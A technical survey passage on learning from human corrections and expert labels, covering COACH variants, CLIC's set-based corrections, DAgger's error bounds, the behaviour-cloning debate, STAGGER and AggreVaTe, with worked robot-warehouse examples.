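One remedy is to delete the label that a correction has made obsolete. Wout and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from stored examples, gives similar ones the most weight, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If it stored both an old command and its corrected version for nearly the same state, it would output roughly their average, and the correction would have only half its intended effect. Their algorithm therefore replaces the most similar stored label with the new one when the policy's uncertainty in that state is low. When the uncertainty is high, no similar example is stored, so the algorithm adds the new label without deleting any.

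The uncertainties also replace the fixed error size. The change to the action is

r = σ_p(s) + σ_h(s, a) + c,

where σ_p is the policy's uncertainty in the state and σ_h is the uncertainty of a teacher model that takes both state and action as input. A teacher who keeps saying "more" pushes the command into values that no earlier signal has covered, so σ_h stays high and the steps stay large. If the signals alternate, the command returns to values already covered and the steps shrink.

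With simulated teachers, this Gaussian-process method learned faster than corrective COACH at swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole, although the two methods' final results on the pendulum were about equal. In a lunar-landing game, corrective COACH failed altogether because its designers had to set the features by hand and could not find workable ones for so many dimensions. The Gaussian-process method landed well even when 20% of the corrections were wrong. With four human teachers, it again did far better in the landing game, but there was no statistically reliable difference on the two easier tasks. Wout and colleagues observe that people adapt and can give several corrections in a row when one has too little effect.

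López Bosque's remedy, batched deep COACH, recalculates the label at each replay. The memory stores the state, the action and the teacher's signal instead of a target, and a second network learns from these to predict the signal for any state and action. During replay, the algorithm takes an old state, computes the current policy's action there, and applies the correction that the second network predicts. If the policy now outputs 0.4 in the bend and the network correctly predicts "more", the target is above 0.4, and the old value of 0.2 is not used.

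This made the results far less sensitive to the error size. In the puck task, batched deep COACH approached 100% success at all three error sizes tested. López Bosque then made the tasks harder by describing the scene in absolute positions instead of relative ones. Deep COACH lost around 20 percentage points in all three tasks, while the batched version lost about 5 in the puck and drawer tasks.

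The method now depends on the second network, which is trained on a memory containing only steps that the teacher corrected, with no examples of acceptable actions. If every signal in the bend so far has been "more", nothing in the memory indicates that the corrections should stop at 0.5.

### Reading the correction as a set

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the single target with a set of actions. Their method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), builds this set from the robot's action and the corrected one. The set must contain the corrected action, exclude the robot's action and include at least one optimal action, but it may also include bad ones. Behaviour cloning is the special case in which the set contains only the corrected action.

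The simplest set is a *half-space*, which contains every action at least as close to the corrected action as to the robot's. If the correction is "more" when the robot's action is 0, the corrected action is 0.2, so the set is every command from 0.1 upwards. The set includes both the best command and 0.4, so if the policy has since moved to 0.4, the old correction no longer pulls it back towards 0.2.

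With many action dimensions, a half-space rules out too little. A robot arm that gets the signal "further right" could satisfy it while also moving sharply up or down. Li and colleagues therefore intersect many half-spaces to form a *polytope*, which approaches a cone as their number grows. The cone starts just beyond the robot's action and opens in the direction of the correction. The more the designer trusts that direction, the smaller they make the cone's opening angle α. At α = 30°, the cone still contains the best action if the direction is off by up to about 15°. At α = 180°, the cone is a half-space.

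The third shape, a *ball*, is for absolute corrections. It is centred on the teacher's action, and its radius is (1 − ε) times the distance between the teacher's action and the robot's. If the robot's steering action is 0, the teacher's is 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the ball runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The ball shrinks as the robot's action approaches the teacher's, and it is nearly a point when ε is close to 1.

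Applied to the three relative corrections from the bend, the readings give very different results. The ball here uses ε = 0.5.

| Robot's command | Signal | Stored target | Half-space | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more | 0.2 | 0.1 and above | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 | more | 0.4 | 0.3 and above | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | less | 0.5 | 0.6 and below | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| All three together | | average 0.37 | 0.3 to 0.6 | no common value |

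The half-spaces narrow the choice to a range around 0.5. The balls contradict one another because the first excludes the best command.

### From sets to a policy

CLIC doesn't store or compute the intersection. It trains the policy on every correction with the loss

−log π(set | s),

which is the any-label loss from the previous section with a region of actions in place of the teacher's list.

A hard boundary is difficult for a neural network to learn, so CLIC gives each action a degree of membership m(a) between 0 and 1. For a half-space,

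m(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

where d is the distance from a to the robot's action minus its distance to the corrected action, and T sets how soft the boundary is. For a polytope, m(a) is the product of the memberships in its half-spaces. CLIC multiplies the current policy by m(a), rescales the result into probabilities, and trains the policy towards this target distribution. With the target held fixed during the update, the gradient equals that of

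−log Σ m(a) π(a|s).

This loss is the critique loss of Judah and colleagues, except that q(a), the probability that an action is on the teacher's list, is replaced by m(a). CLIC estimates the sum from 512 sampled actions plus the robot's action and the corrected action.

Suppose the policy chooses the commands 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher says "more" at 0. With a hard boundary, the target distribution is 0, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The command 0.25 gains the most because it was the most likely command left, and the teacher has to say "more" again at 0.25 to rule it out. Li and colleagues also tried a target that weights all sampled actions in the set equally, and it performed much worse. A set can contain many bad actions, and equal weights push the policy towards those too.

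For a single state, they give three conditions under which repeated corrections leave only optimal actions in the intersection:

- The policy always gives some probability to the current intersection.
- Whenever the policy picks a suboptimal action, there is some chance that the teacher corrects it.
- Every correction produces a set with at least one optimal action in it.

The argument is that the intersection can only shrink, because any bad action left in it will eventually be chosen, the teacher will eventually correct it, and the new set will exclude it. This requires two assumptions beyond the stated conditions. The policy must give some probability to every remaining bad region, not just to the intersection as a whole, and the sets must share an optimal action. If every command from 0.4 to 0.6 were optimal, a set above 0.55 and a set below 0.45 would each satisfy the third condition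 but not overlap. This second problem doesn't arise when there is only one optimal action. The larger limitation is practical, since a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. CLIC relies on the network to generalize corrections to similar states, and the proof doesn't cover that.

It also doesn't cover tasks with separate good solutions. For example, a robot may be able to pass a pallet straight ahead equally well with a command of −0.5 or 0.5. When its command is 0, the teacher says "more" on one run and "less" on another. The stored targets are 0.2 and −0.2, and their average sends the robot into the pallet. Intersecting the two half-spaces fails too, because they don't overlap. But the sum of the two losses is lowest when the policy puts half its probability on each side, so the robot can still take either route.

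This only works if the policy can represent two separate peaks. Li and colleagues use an energy-based model, a network that assigns an energy value to each pair of state and action, with lower energy meaning higher probability. Drawing an action from it takes 28.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for CLIC-Explicit, a simpler variant that predicts one action directly and suits tasks with a single good solution.

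### Results with a simulated teacher

The main experiments used four simulated manipulation tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted expert acted as the teacher. Every second step, it gave feedback if the learner's action was more than 0.2 away from its own. Each method had three training runs of 160 episodes each.

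CLIC-Half uses polytopes and CLIC-Circular uses balls. Two of the baselines, Diffusion Policy and HG-DAgger, learn from point labels. Diffusion Policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, while HG-DAgger has the teacher take over control. Li and colleagues ran all methods in the same interactive loop. The table gives average success over the four tasks.

| Feedback | CLIC-Half | CLIC-Circular | Diffusion Policy | HG-DAgger | Batched deep COACH |
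|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate absolute corrections | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.776 | n/a |
| Absolute, with Gaussian noise | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.340 | 0.172 | n/a |
| Absolute, direction off by 45° | 0.884 | 0.960 | 0.299 | 0.275 | n/a |
| Relative corrections | 0.933 | 0.000 | 0.015 | n/a | 0.393 |

(Some averages in the paper don't match the task results they summarise. For Diffusion Policy with direction errors it prints 0.399, but the four results average 0.299.)

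Treating corrections as sets of actions gave no clear advantage over Diffusion Policy when the labels were accurate, but it did better when they were wrong. The Gaussian noise was severe, with a variance equal to half the squared distance between the robot's action and the best one, and a point-label method is trained to reproduce that noise.

Diffusion Policy's near-zero score on relative corrections is weak evidence about diffusion models, because it was given improved actions as if they were optimal, a clear case of the ageing problem. COACH is a fairer comparison for CLIC-Half. The paper calls this baseline D-COACH, but its appendix identifies it as the batched version, so its score of 0.393 already includes López Bosque's remedy. CLIC-Half also has a more expressive policy than COACH, which may explain part of the difference between them. However, CLIC-Explicit, which like COACH predicts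 a single action, averaged 0.652, so sets seem to help even with a simple policy. The exception was the nut-and-peg task, where CLIC-Explicit succeeded 6.5% of the time and batched deep COACH 24.3%.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the effect of the set more cleanly. They trained energy-based models on six or seven noisy labels for a single state. With point labels, the model formed a separate energy minimum at each label. With balls at ε = 0.5, its minima lay close to the true best action. As they increased ε and the balls shrank, the separate minima returned.

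However, a set that only ranks two actions can be too weak. Proxy value propagation, a baseline that only scores the teacher's action above the robot's, never succeeded on three of the four tasks, even with accurate labels.

CLIC's sets were also adjusted to the type of feedback, which gave it help that most of the baselines lacked. CLIC-Half used an opening angle of 30° for accurate and relative corrections and 100° for noisy and partial ones. A variant of Diffusion Policy given information about how the labels were corrupted reached 0.795 under Gaussian noise, compared with 0.340 for the standard version. Much of the gap between CLIC and the baselines may therefore come from prior information about the type of error.

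### When the set has the wrong shape

CLIC-Circular was the best method in the first three rows of the table but scored zero in the fourth. Its ball contains the best action only if that action is near the corrected one. With a relative correction, the corrected action is just 0.2 from the robot's, however far away the best action is. In the bend, even the largest possible ball around 0.2 ends at 0.4, so it excludes the best command. The third condition therefore fails, and more corrections of the same kind can't fix this.

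A poorly chosen opening angle α can cause failure in the same way. On the nut-and-peg task, with directions off by 45°, success dropped when α was below 90°, where the cone starts to miss the best action. With accurate directions, success dropped above 120° because the cone let in too many bad actions. Designers therefore need to know what kind of correction the teacher is giving and roughly how accurate it is. If they are unsure, the wider set is the safer choice. CLIC-Half never scored below 0.88 in the table, and with accurate labels it scored only 0.02 lower than the ball.

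Shape also matters when feedback is partial. In the two-arm task, the teacher corrected one arm at a time, and the label for the other arm was whatever the robot had just done. A point-label method imitates the whole label, including the half the teacher didn't judge. CLIC-Half succeeded 99.0% of the time, CLIC-Circular 92.0% and Diffusion Policy 89.7%. CLIC-Half's wide cone leaves the uncorrected arm largely free, whereas CLIC-Circular's ball keeps it close to its old action. Imitating the uncorrected half reduced success only modestly here, perhaps because the teacher corrected each arm in turn.

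### On real robots

Li and colleagues tested CLIC with human teachers on a robot arm in three tasks. In the first, the arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, which often requires deciding which block to move first. From ten difficult starting positions, CLIC-Half succeeded eight times, Diffusion Policy three times and an energy-based model with point labels once. The baselines learned offline from the data collected while teaching CLIC. CLIC trained offline on the same data did about as well as the interactive version, so offline training alone probably doesn't explain the gap. From easy starting positions, all methods performed similarly.

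In the second task, the arm had to catch a ball swinging on a string. The task is too fast for most people to demonstrate by remote control, so the teacher gave relative corrections to either the arm's movement or the gripper. After 74 minutes of teaching, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and 40% of the time on the first. Li and colleagues tested no other method on this task.

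The third task was pouring marbles from a bottle into a bowl. The teacher began with absolute corrections, because steering the arm directly was easier while the policy was still poor. Around episode 16, the teacher switched to relative corrections to make small adjustments. Success rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% at episode 41. The teacher switched correction types by pressing a key, so the system did not have to infer the type.

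## Expert labels on the states the learner reaches

An expert's label naming the right action for a state doesn't go out of date, unlike a relative correction, but the choice of states to label still matters. Behaviour cloning uses the states that the expert visits, whereas Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) argued in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for labelling the states that the learner visits.

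Suppose an expert always drives the warehouse robot down the middle of an aisle, and a policy cloned from the recordings makes one small steering error. The robot is now close to the shelves, where the expert never drove. The policy has no examples from there, so its next action may take the robot even closer. This is *compounding error*, in which a mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely. More recordings of perfect driving would not help, because they would all show the middle of the aisle. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, the learner drives and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches.

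### Two bounds on the extra cost

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps. For behaviour cloning, ε is measured on the expert's states, and the bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Ross and colleagues take this result from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). It can be sketched for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. If the two policies run with the same random outcomes, they stay in the same states as long as they choose the same actions, so their first disagreement happens in a state that the expert visits. The chance of a disagreement anywhere in the episode is therefore at most Tε. After that the learner may do anything, but the remaining steps add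 at most T to the total cost. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the maximum cost of an episode, so it guarantees nothing. A policy can reach that maximum. One that always errs at the first step and never again on the expert's states has an average error of 0.01 over 100 steps. If the first error ruins the run, every run has a cost of 100. If the errors are spread evenly across the steps and the first one still ruins everything after it, the expected cost is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. An error rate of 1% when the program sees the correct previous item can become about 29 mistakes in 100 when it relies on its own output.

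The second bound measures ε on the learner's own states and brings in the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. At t = 0 this is the expert's policy and at t = T it is the learner's, so the total cost difference is the sum of T differences, one for each additional step the learner controls. The runs with t − 1 and t learner steps differ only in who chooses the action at step t. If the learner and expert agree there, the costs are equal; otherwise, the extra cost is at most u. Each difference is thus at most u times the probability of a disagreement at step t, and the T differences add up to at most uTε.

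With u = 2, this comes to 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, because the learner makes one mistake per run on average and each mistake adds at most 2.

The comparison between 100 and 2 needs care, because ε is the error on the expert's states in the first bound and on the learner's own states in the second. A cloned policy with an error of 0.01 on the expert's states may err far more often on the states it reaches itself, and the second bound then applies with that higher error. Collecting labels on the learner's states is meant to make that error small.

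The second bound, uTε, is also low only when u is small. If a wrong turn leads into a side aisle and the expert can bring the robot back within ten steps, u is at most 10 however long the run is. But if one wrong action can send the robot off the edge of the loading dock, u is as large as the number of steps left, so it grows with T and the bound is no better than T²ε. Labels on the learner's states teach the robot to recover from mistakes, which doesn't help if it can't recover from the first one.

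### DAgger line by line

The algorithm runs for N rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy that at each step follows the expert with probability βᵢ and the learner's policy πᵢ otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for one or more episodes of T steps.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in every state of those episodes, whoever was in control.
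5. Add the pairs of state and expert action to D.
6. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After the last round, return whichever of the policies does best in validation.

The mixing rate βᵢ usually starts at 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. It can then drop straight to 0 or decay gradually, for instance by half each round. Early policies make mistakes that lead to states later policies never visit, and letting the expert act part of the time reduces the number of labels used on those states. But the data then no longer come purely from the learner's state distribution. Ross and colleagues show that the mixed and pure distributions differ by at most 2Tβᵢ. Since the difference can never exceed 2, this bound is informative only when βᵢ is below 1/T. With T = 100, a rate that halves each round falls below this threshold in round 8, and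 one that shrinks by a tenth each round does so in round 45. The theory requires only that the average of βᵢ over all rounds tends to zero.

Two earlier methods had also trained on the learner's states. Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step, in order, so it is impractical for long tasks and can't be stopped early. SMILe adds a new policy to a random mixture in every round, so at any step the learner may follow one of the worse policies. DAgger instead produces a single deterministic policy.

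The expert has to label every state the learner reaches, which is a lot of work. Some later versions of the method require fewer labels. Others change who is in control, because constant switching between policy and expert makes corrections difficult, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes.

### No-regret learning

DAgger trains each policy on states reached by earlier policies, but each new policy changes the states the robot reaches, so it isn't obvious that any policy will do well on its own states. The proof that one does relies on *online learning*, in which a learner picks a policy in each round and only then finds out that round's loss function, which can change in any way between rounds. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

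In DAgger, the loss for round i is the error on the states reached in round i. Training on all of D means picking the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far, a strategy called "follow the leader". This strategy is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a minimum curvature. After 50 rounds, for example, one more round adds only 2% to the data, so the best policy hardly changes.

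Suppose that the expert drives only in the first round. The rest of the argument is short:

- Let ε_N be the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. Since regret vanishes, the average error of DAgger's policies, each on its own states, approaches ε_N or falls below it.
- At least one of these policies is no worse than their average.
- That policy therefore has an error of about ε_N or less on its own states, and the second bound applies to it.

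After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. That policy may not be the last one, so DAgger uses validation to choose which policy to return.

ε_N can still be large. If the learner's policies are too simple to match the expert in all the states collected, even the best of them has a high error. *Physical AI* makes the same point and adds that the bounds don't guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues do prove a finite-data version, but it is stated relative to the training error and requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For u = 2 and T = 100, that is 40,000 rounds, before constants. Their experiments used 20, so the theorem as stated does little to explain the good results below.

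### The 2011 experiments

The first test was Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each game image, and the learner was a linear function of the pixels in a 25 × 19 version of the image. The track floats in space, and when the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, since most of them looked alike and none showed how to recover. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

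In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner set four buttons five times a second from 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and recent actions. It was scored on the distance Mario covered per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. Cloning again stopped improving. Its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped early and so never showed what to do right in front of one. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert chose actions only in the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share of actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little expert control freed Mario from places where the learner would otherwise have collected the same state again and again. The learner improved much more slowly when the expert's share shrank by only a tenth per round, which left the expert still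 choosing about one action in seven in round 20.

The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous prediction as one of the inputs. The data contained about 6,600 words. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Cloning, which trained with the correct previous letter, got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. A small gain is expected here because a wrong prediction changes only a small part of the next input. For the same reason, an older method called SEARN did about as well even in its most aggressive setting, which had been unstable in the Mario game.

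### Is interaction needed at all?

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge the T² bound, which had long been the standard argument against behaviour cloning. They assume that the learner's set of candidate policies contains the expert's policy (*realizability*), and they train with the loss −log π(a|s). Summed over an episode, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so cloning amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of entire trajectories.

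Standard theory then limits the chance that the cloned policy departs from a deterministic expert *anywhere* in an episode. With n recorded trajectories and B candidate policies, this chance is at most on the order of log B / n. If R is the most that an episode can return, one departure costs at most R, so the shortfall in return is at most on the order of

R log B / n.

For 1,000 candidate policies and 700 demonstrations, log B / n is about 0.01. With R = 100, the shortfall is then about 1, leaving constants aside. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step and multiplies it by T to limit the chance of any mistake in the episode. The newer one limits that chance directly, so T matters only in so far as R grows with it. (If the expert acts partly at random, the general bound shrinks only with the square root of n.)

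Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even if the expert labels the learner's own trajectories. This is a worst-case result, meaning that interaction brings no gain on some problems but may still help on others. One exception they discuss is policies with a separate rule for every time step. There are then so many candidate policies that log B grows with T, and interaction can be worthwhile if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss.

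All of this is consistent with the flat learning curves of 2011. Realizability almost certainly failed in the Mario game, because the planner acted on information that the learner could not see. A linear function of the pixels is also unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, mention such mismatches as one explanation for the practical success of DAgger and related methods.

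### Counting single labels

Li and Zhang (2024, revised 2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that Foster and colleagues count labelled trajectories, so a query about one state counts as much as a query about a thousand. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. They treat one recorded expert action as 1 unit of annotation effort and one label requested during learning as k units, where k is at least 1 because interrupting an expert is more trouble than recording one.

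Their algorithm, STAGGER, is DAgger with one label per round. The current policy runs for an episode, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, the expert names the right action there, and the learner updates at once. To use the result, one draws one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Leaving out a term for the confidence level, the shortfall is at most

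uT log B / N.

The same money would buy kN recorded actions, or kN/T whole demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is RT log B / (kN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when k is below R/u, which is 50 for R = 100 and u = 2. With these values, 1,000 candidate policies and a budget that buys 100,000 recorded actions, or 1,000 demonstrations, cloning has a bound of about 0.69. STAGGER's bound is 0.014 at k = 1, 0.14 at k = 10 and 0.69 at k = 50.

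Labelling whole trajectories would lose much of this advantage, because the learner would have to wait for T labels before it could use the first. Li and Zhang also analyse a version that works this way, and it matches the rate of cloning, counted in trajectories, without any assumption about u. So even when the learner can't recover from mistakes, interaction needn't use more trajectories than cloning does, though each may take more effort to collect.

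STAGGER's theory relies on the strict assumptions that the expert is deterministic and one of the candidate policies, that the set of candidates is finite, and that actions are discrete. The online learner in the proof keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network. The analysis also leaves out the effort of running the robot, although each label uses up an episode. That may be reasonable in a simulator, but collecting 1,000 labels on a real robot would take 1,000 runs.

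It is also not quite clear how much of the advantage comes from the learner's own states. Li and Zhang point out that the lower bound of Foster and colleagues rests on a problem in which the agent never leaves its starting state, so a whole labelled trajectory contains no more information than one label. STAGGER needs about T times fewer labels there because it avoids requesting repeats. But the states in that problem don't depend on the policy, so a learner that could request single labels on the expert's states would save just as much.

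### Demonstrations first, questions later

Most projects have some demonstrations before any interaction starts. WARM-STAGGER, a hybrid version of STAGGER, uses them to discard every candidate policy that disagrees with them anywhere, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Li and Zhang prove that its shortfall is at most the smaller of two bounds, one for the demonstrations and one for the interactive labels. The demonstration bound can be up to T times looser than the one for plain cloning when all time steps share one rule, but they conjecture that this factor is unnecessary.

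A problem about walking along a cliff is designed to show that the combination can beat both of its parts. On the edge, any wrong action sends the agent over the cliff permanently. Even the expert sometimes drifts from the edge onto a safe slope. There, the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area, where an agent that doesn't know the way out stays until the episode ends.

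The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning never learns how to leave it and has to learn nearly the whole slope instead. STAGGER alone has a *cold-start problem* because its early policies fall off the cliff before they have seen much of the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a label for the rest area. In the theorem, at most three interactive labels suffice to match the expert with probability at least one half. Li and Zhang also simulated a version with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states. Cloning still did poorly after it had seen 80% of the slope, while WARM-STAGGER with 800 recorded actions needed far fewer labels than either baseline. With only 200 recorded actions, it first had to explore the edge, as STAGGER does. The theorem assumes that a learner acts at random in every unlabelled state. This puts cloning at a disadvantage, since a real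 network might handle most of the slope after seeing part of it.

The more realistic tests used four MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated legged bodies learn to move forward. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the expert was a trained network. With the same number of labels, STAGGER learned faster and more steadily than cloning. With half as many, it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks, and the gains were largest on the harder ones, HalfCheetah and Walker. Li and Zhang see a benefit on Walker even at k = 3.

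The hybrid tests used a budget of 400 on the two easier tasks and 1,200 on the other two, and an eighth, a quarter or half of it went to demonstrations. At k = 1, WARM-STAGGER did better than STAGGER on Ant and about as well on the other three tasks. At k = 2, it outperformed both baselines if the share of demonstrations was well chosen. The version that labels whole trajectories did much worse than STAGGER on Ant and HalfCheetah, where a bad early policy keeps collecting poor states until the episode ends. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker, where a fall ends the episode.

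These results favour interaction partly because cloning had less varied data. Its 400 labels were for consecutive states from a recording of the expert and covered less than half of one episode, while STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different episodes. Sampling from that many episodes would have made the data more varied even if the expert had been in control, and the experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of labelling the learner's own states. Longer runs, with budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 labels, showed the same pattern, but cloning's recordings still amounted to only two to four full episodes.

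### When the expert sometimes errs

Sriraman and colleagues still assume realizability, but they don't assume that the expert is always right. In their model, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match the good policy, although it only sees that policy's actions mixed with noise.

With recordings alone, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with task length, by a factor of (1 − η)^(−(T + 2)). For η = 0.1 and T = 100, that factor is about 46,000. An expert who errs at one step in ten completes 100 steps without error about once in 38,000 runs, so if errors lead off the good path, the later states on that path hardly ever appear in the recordings. A learner that has mastered the early steps can reach those states itself and tell from repeated labels there which action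 is usually right. With labels on the learner's own states, the number of rounds needed grows only with T². Both results assume that the learner knows the noise distribution. If it doesn't, but the good policy is deterministic, interaction still works under a limit on how strong and concentrated the noise may be.

They tested this on language models, where the method is called *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes a text, and a teacher model indicates what it would have written at each point. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time. The other was solving school mathematics problems, with a teacher made erratic by a high sampling temperature. Their version of the method clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly matched it when the teacher was accurate. So the finding that cloning can't be improved on in general depends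 heavily on the expert being flawless.

### The right action and the good/bad mark

The tutorial *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents a human's positive and negative evaluations as reward and DAgger as an interactive extension of behaviour cloning. The two kinds of feedback are easy to confuse because both concern single actions in states that the learner reaches. The expert in DAgger names an action based only on the state, whereas a human evaluator judges the action that the robot took.

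If the robot goes left at the junction, DAgger's expert labels the state "straight", while a critic labels the robot's action "bad". In the Mario game, which has 16 button combinations, "bad" would rule out only one of them. The two labels give the same information only when the robot has just done what the expert would have done, since "good" then identifies the expert's action.

The difference also affects the proof. If the expert's label is "straight", we can compute the error of every candidate policy in that state, including policies that have never run. Follow the leader needs these errors to find the policy that would have done best so far. The critique "left is bad" shows that policies that go left are wrong there, but not whether a policy that goes right is. This is called *bandit feedback* in online learning, and it requires different algorithms that deliberately try the other actions,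 so DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply to critiques.

A critic's mark is fairer than an expert's label when more than one action is good. A critic can mark the robot's right turn at the junction as good, but DAgger counts the same turn as an error if the label is "straight", even though the turn doesn't hurt performance. This makes the uTε bound looser than it needs to be.

Like a critique, DAgger's label doesn't show how serious a mistake is, and u accounts for this only as a worst case. AggreVaTe, a later algorithm related to DAgger, therefore trains the learner on the expert's cost-to-go instead of the expert's choice.

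## The case for reading critiques as reward or cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, and in some tasks this favours a disastrous policy. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always chooses "straight ahead". Those labels are easy to match, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once may agree with the expert more often than one that stays on the road.

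The warehouse robot has the same problem at the edge of the loading dock. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the expert's runs have zero cost. A careless swerve adds 0.5 to the cost, and once the robot falls off the dock, every step adds 1.

| Policy | Errors in 100 steps | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the dock but swerves ten times | 10 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Drives off the edge at once, then "straight ahead" | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

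The policy that falls makes a tenth as many errors as the one that swerves, but its cost is twenty times as high. DAgger's bound on the extra cost, uTε, still holds, with u equal to 100 because one wrong action can cost 100 here. But the bound is 100 for the policy that falls and 1,000 for the one that swerves, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

The weighting matters only when the learner is too simple to copy the expert in every state, because the training loss then determines which mistakes remain. If DAgger's final validation measures cost, it can reject the policy that falls, but only if training has also produced a better one.

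### Measuring what a mistake costs

In AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), Ross and Bagnell's remedy, each run produces one training example:

1. Pick a time step t at random from 1 to T.
2. Start a run and let the learner's current policy act up to step t − 1.
3. At step t, try some action a in the state s that the learner has reached.
4. Let the expert take over and finish the run.
5. Add up the cost from step t to the end, and store this total, the expert's *cost-to-go*, with s, t and a.

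The rounds otherwise work as in DAgger, and in the first one the expert drives in step 2 as well.

The stored total shows how much the action matters. If the robot turns into a side aisle, the expert brings it back and the total is only slightly higher than usual. If it goes over the edge of the dock, the expert can't bring it back and the total is very high.

Training on these totals is *cost-sensitive classification*, which minimises the summed cost of the chosen actions rather than the number of wrong ones. Suppose an aisle and the dock edge look the same to the robot's camera, so the policy has to do the same thing in both places.

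| Place | Share of visits | Expert's label | Cost-to-go of straight | Cost-to-go of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.9 | straight | 10 | 12 |
| Dock edge | 0.1 | left | 100 | 10 |
| Average | | | 19 | 11.8 |

A classifier trained on the labels goes straight, which is wrong on 10% of visits and has an average cost of 19. A cost-sensitive classifier goes left, which is wrong on 90% of visits but lowers the average cost to 11.8.

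The table lists a cost for both actions in each place, but an AggreVaTe run measures the cost of only one. Ross and Bagnell's simplest solution is to train a regression model to predict the cost-to-go from the state, the time step and the action. The policy then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

### The guarantee and its price

For the best policy the learner can represent, let x be the average amount by which the cost-to-go of its action exceeds that of the cheapest action, over all the states collected. With enough rounds, and enough data in each, AggreVaTe finds a policy for which

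J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tx.

The proof follows the one for DAgger's bound, but it counts each disagreement at its actual cost instead of the worst-case cost, u. Over 100 steps in the states it visits, the swerving policy makes ten mistakes with a cost of 0.5 each, so x is 0.05 and Tx is 5, which equals its extra cost. For the policy that falls, x is 1 and Tx is 100.

With finite data the guarantee is much weaker. If the algorithm tries actions uniformly at random and uses regression, the extra cost is at most

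2 × √(number of actions) × T × √(excess squared prediction error),

plus terms that shrink as data accumulate. With four actions, T = 100 and an excess squared error of 0.01, this comes to 40. The predictions would then typically be off by only 0.1 on a scale that reaches 100, and the bound would still be 40% of the maximum cost. Ross and Bagnell blame the square root on this particular use of regression and note that other training methods avoid it.

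The larger problem is the expert's time. A 100-step run produces 100 labels in DAgger but only one number in AggreVaTe, and the expert has to drive for about 50 steps on average to produce it. A thousand examples therefore take ten runs and 1,000 expert labels with DAgger, but 1,000 runs and about 50,000 expert actions with AggreVaTe. Measuring the cost of a fall also requires letting the robot fall, unless the expert estimates the cost instead. Ross and Bagnell expect that even a crude estimate, such as "driving off the cliff is very expensive", may improve the policy.

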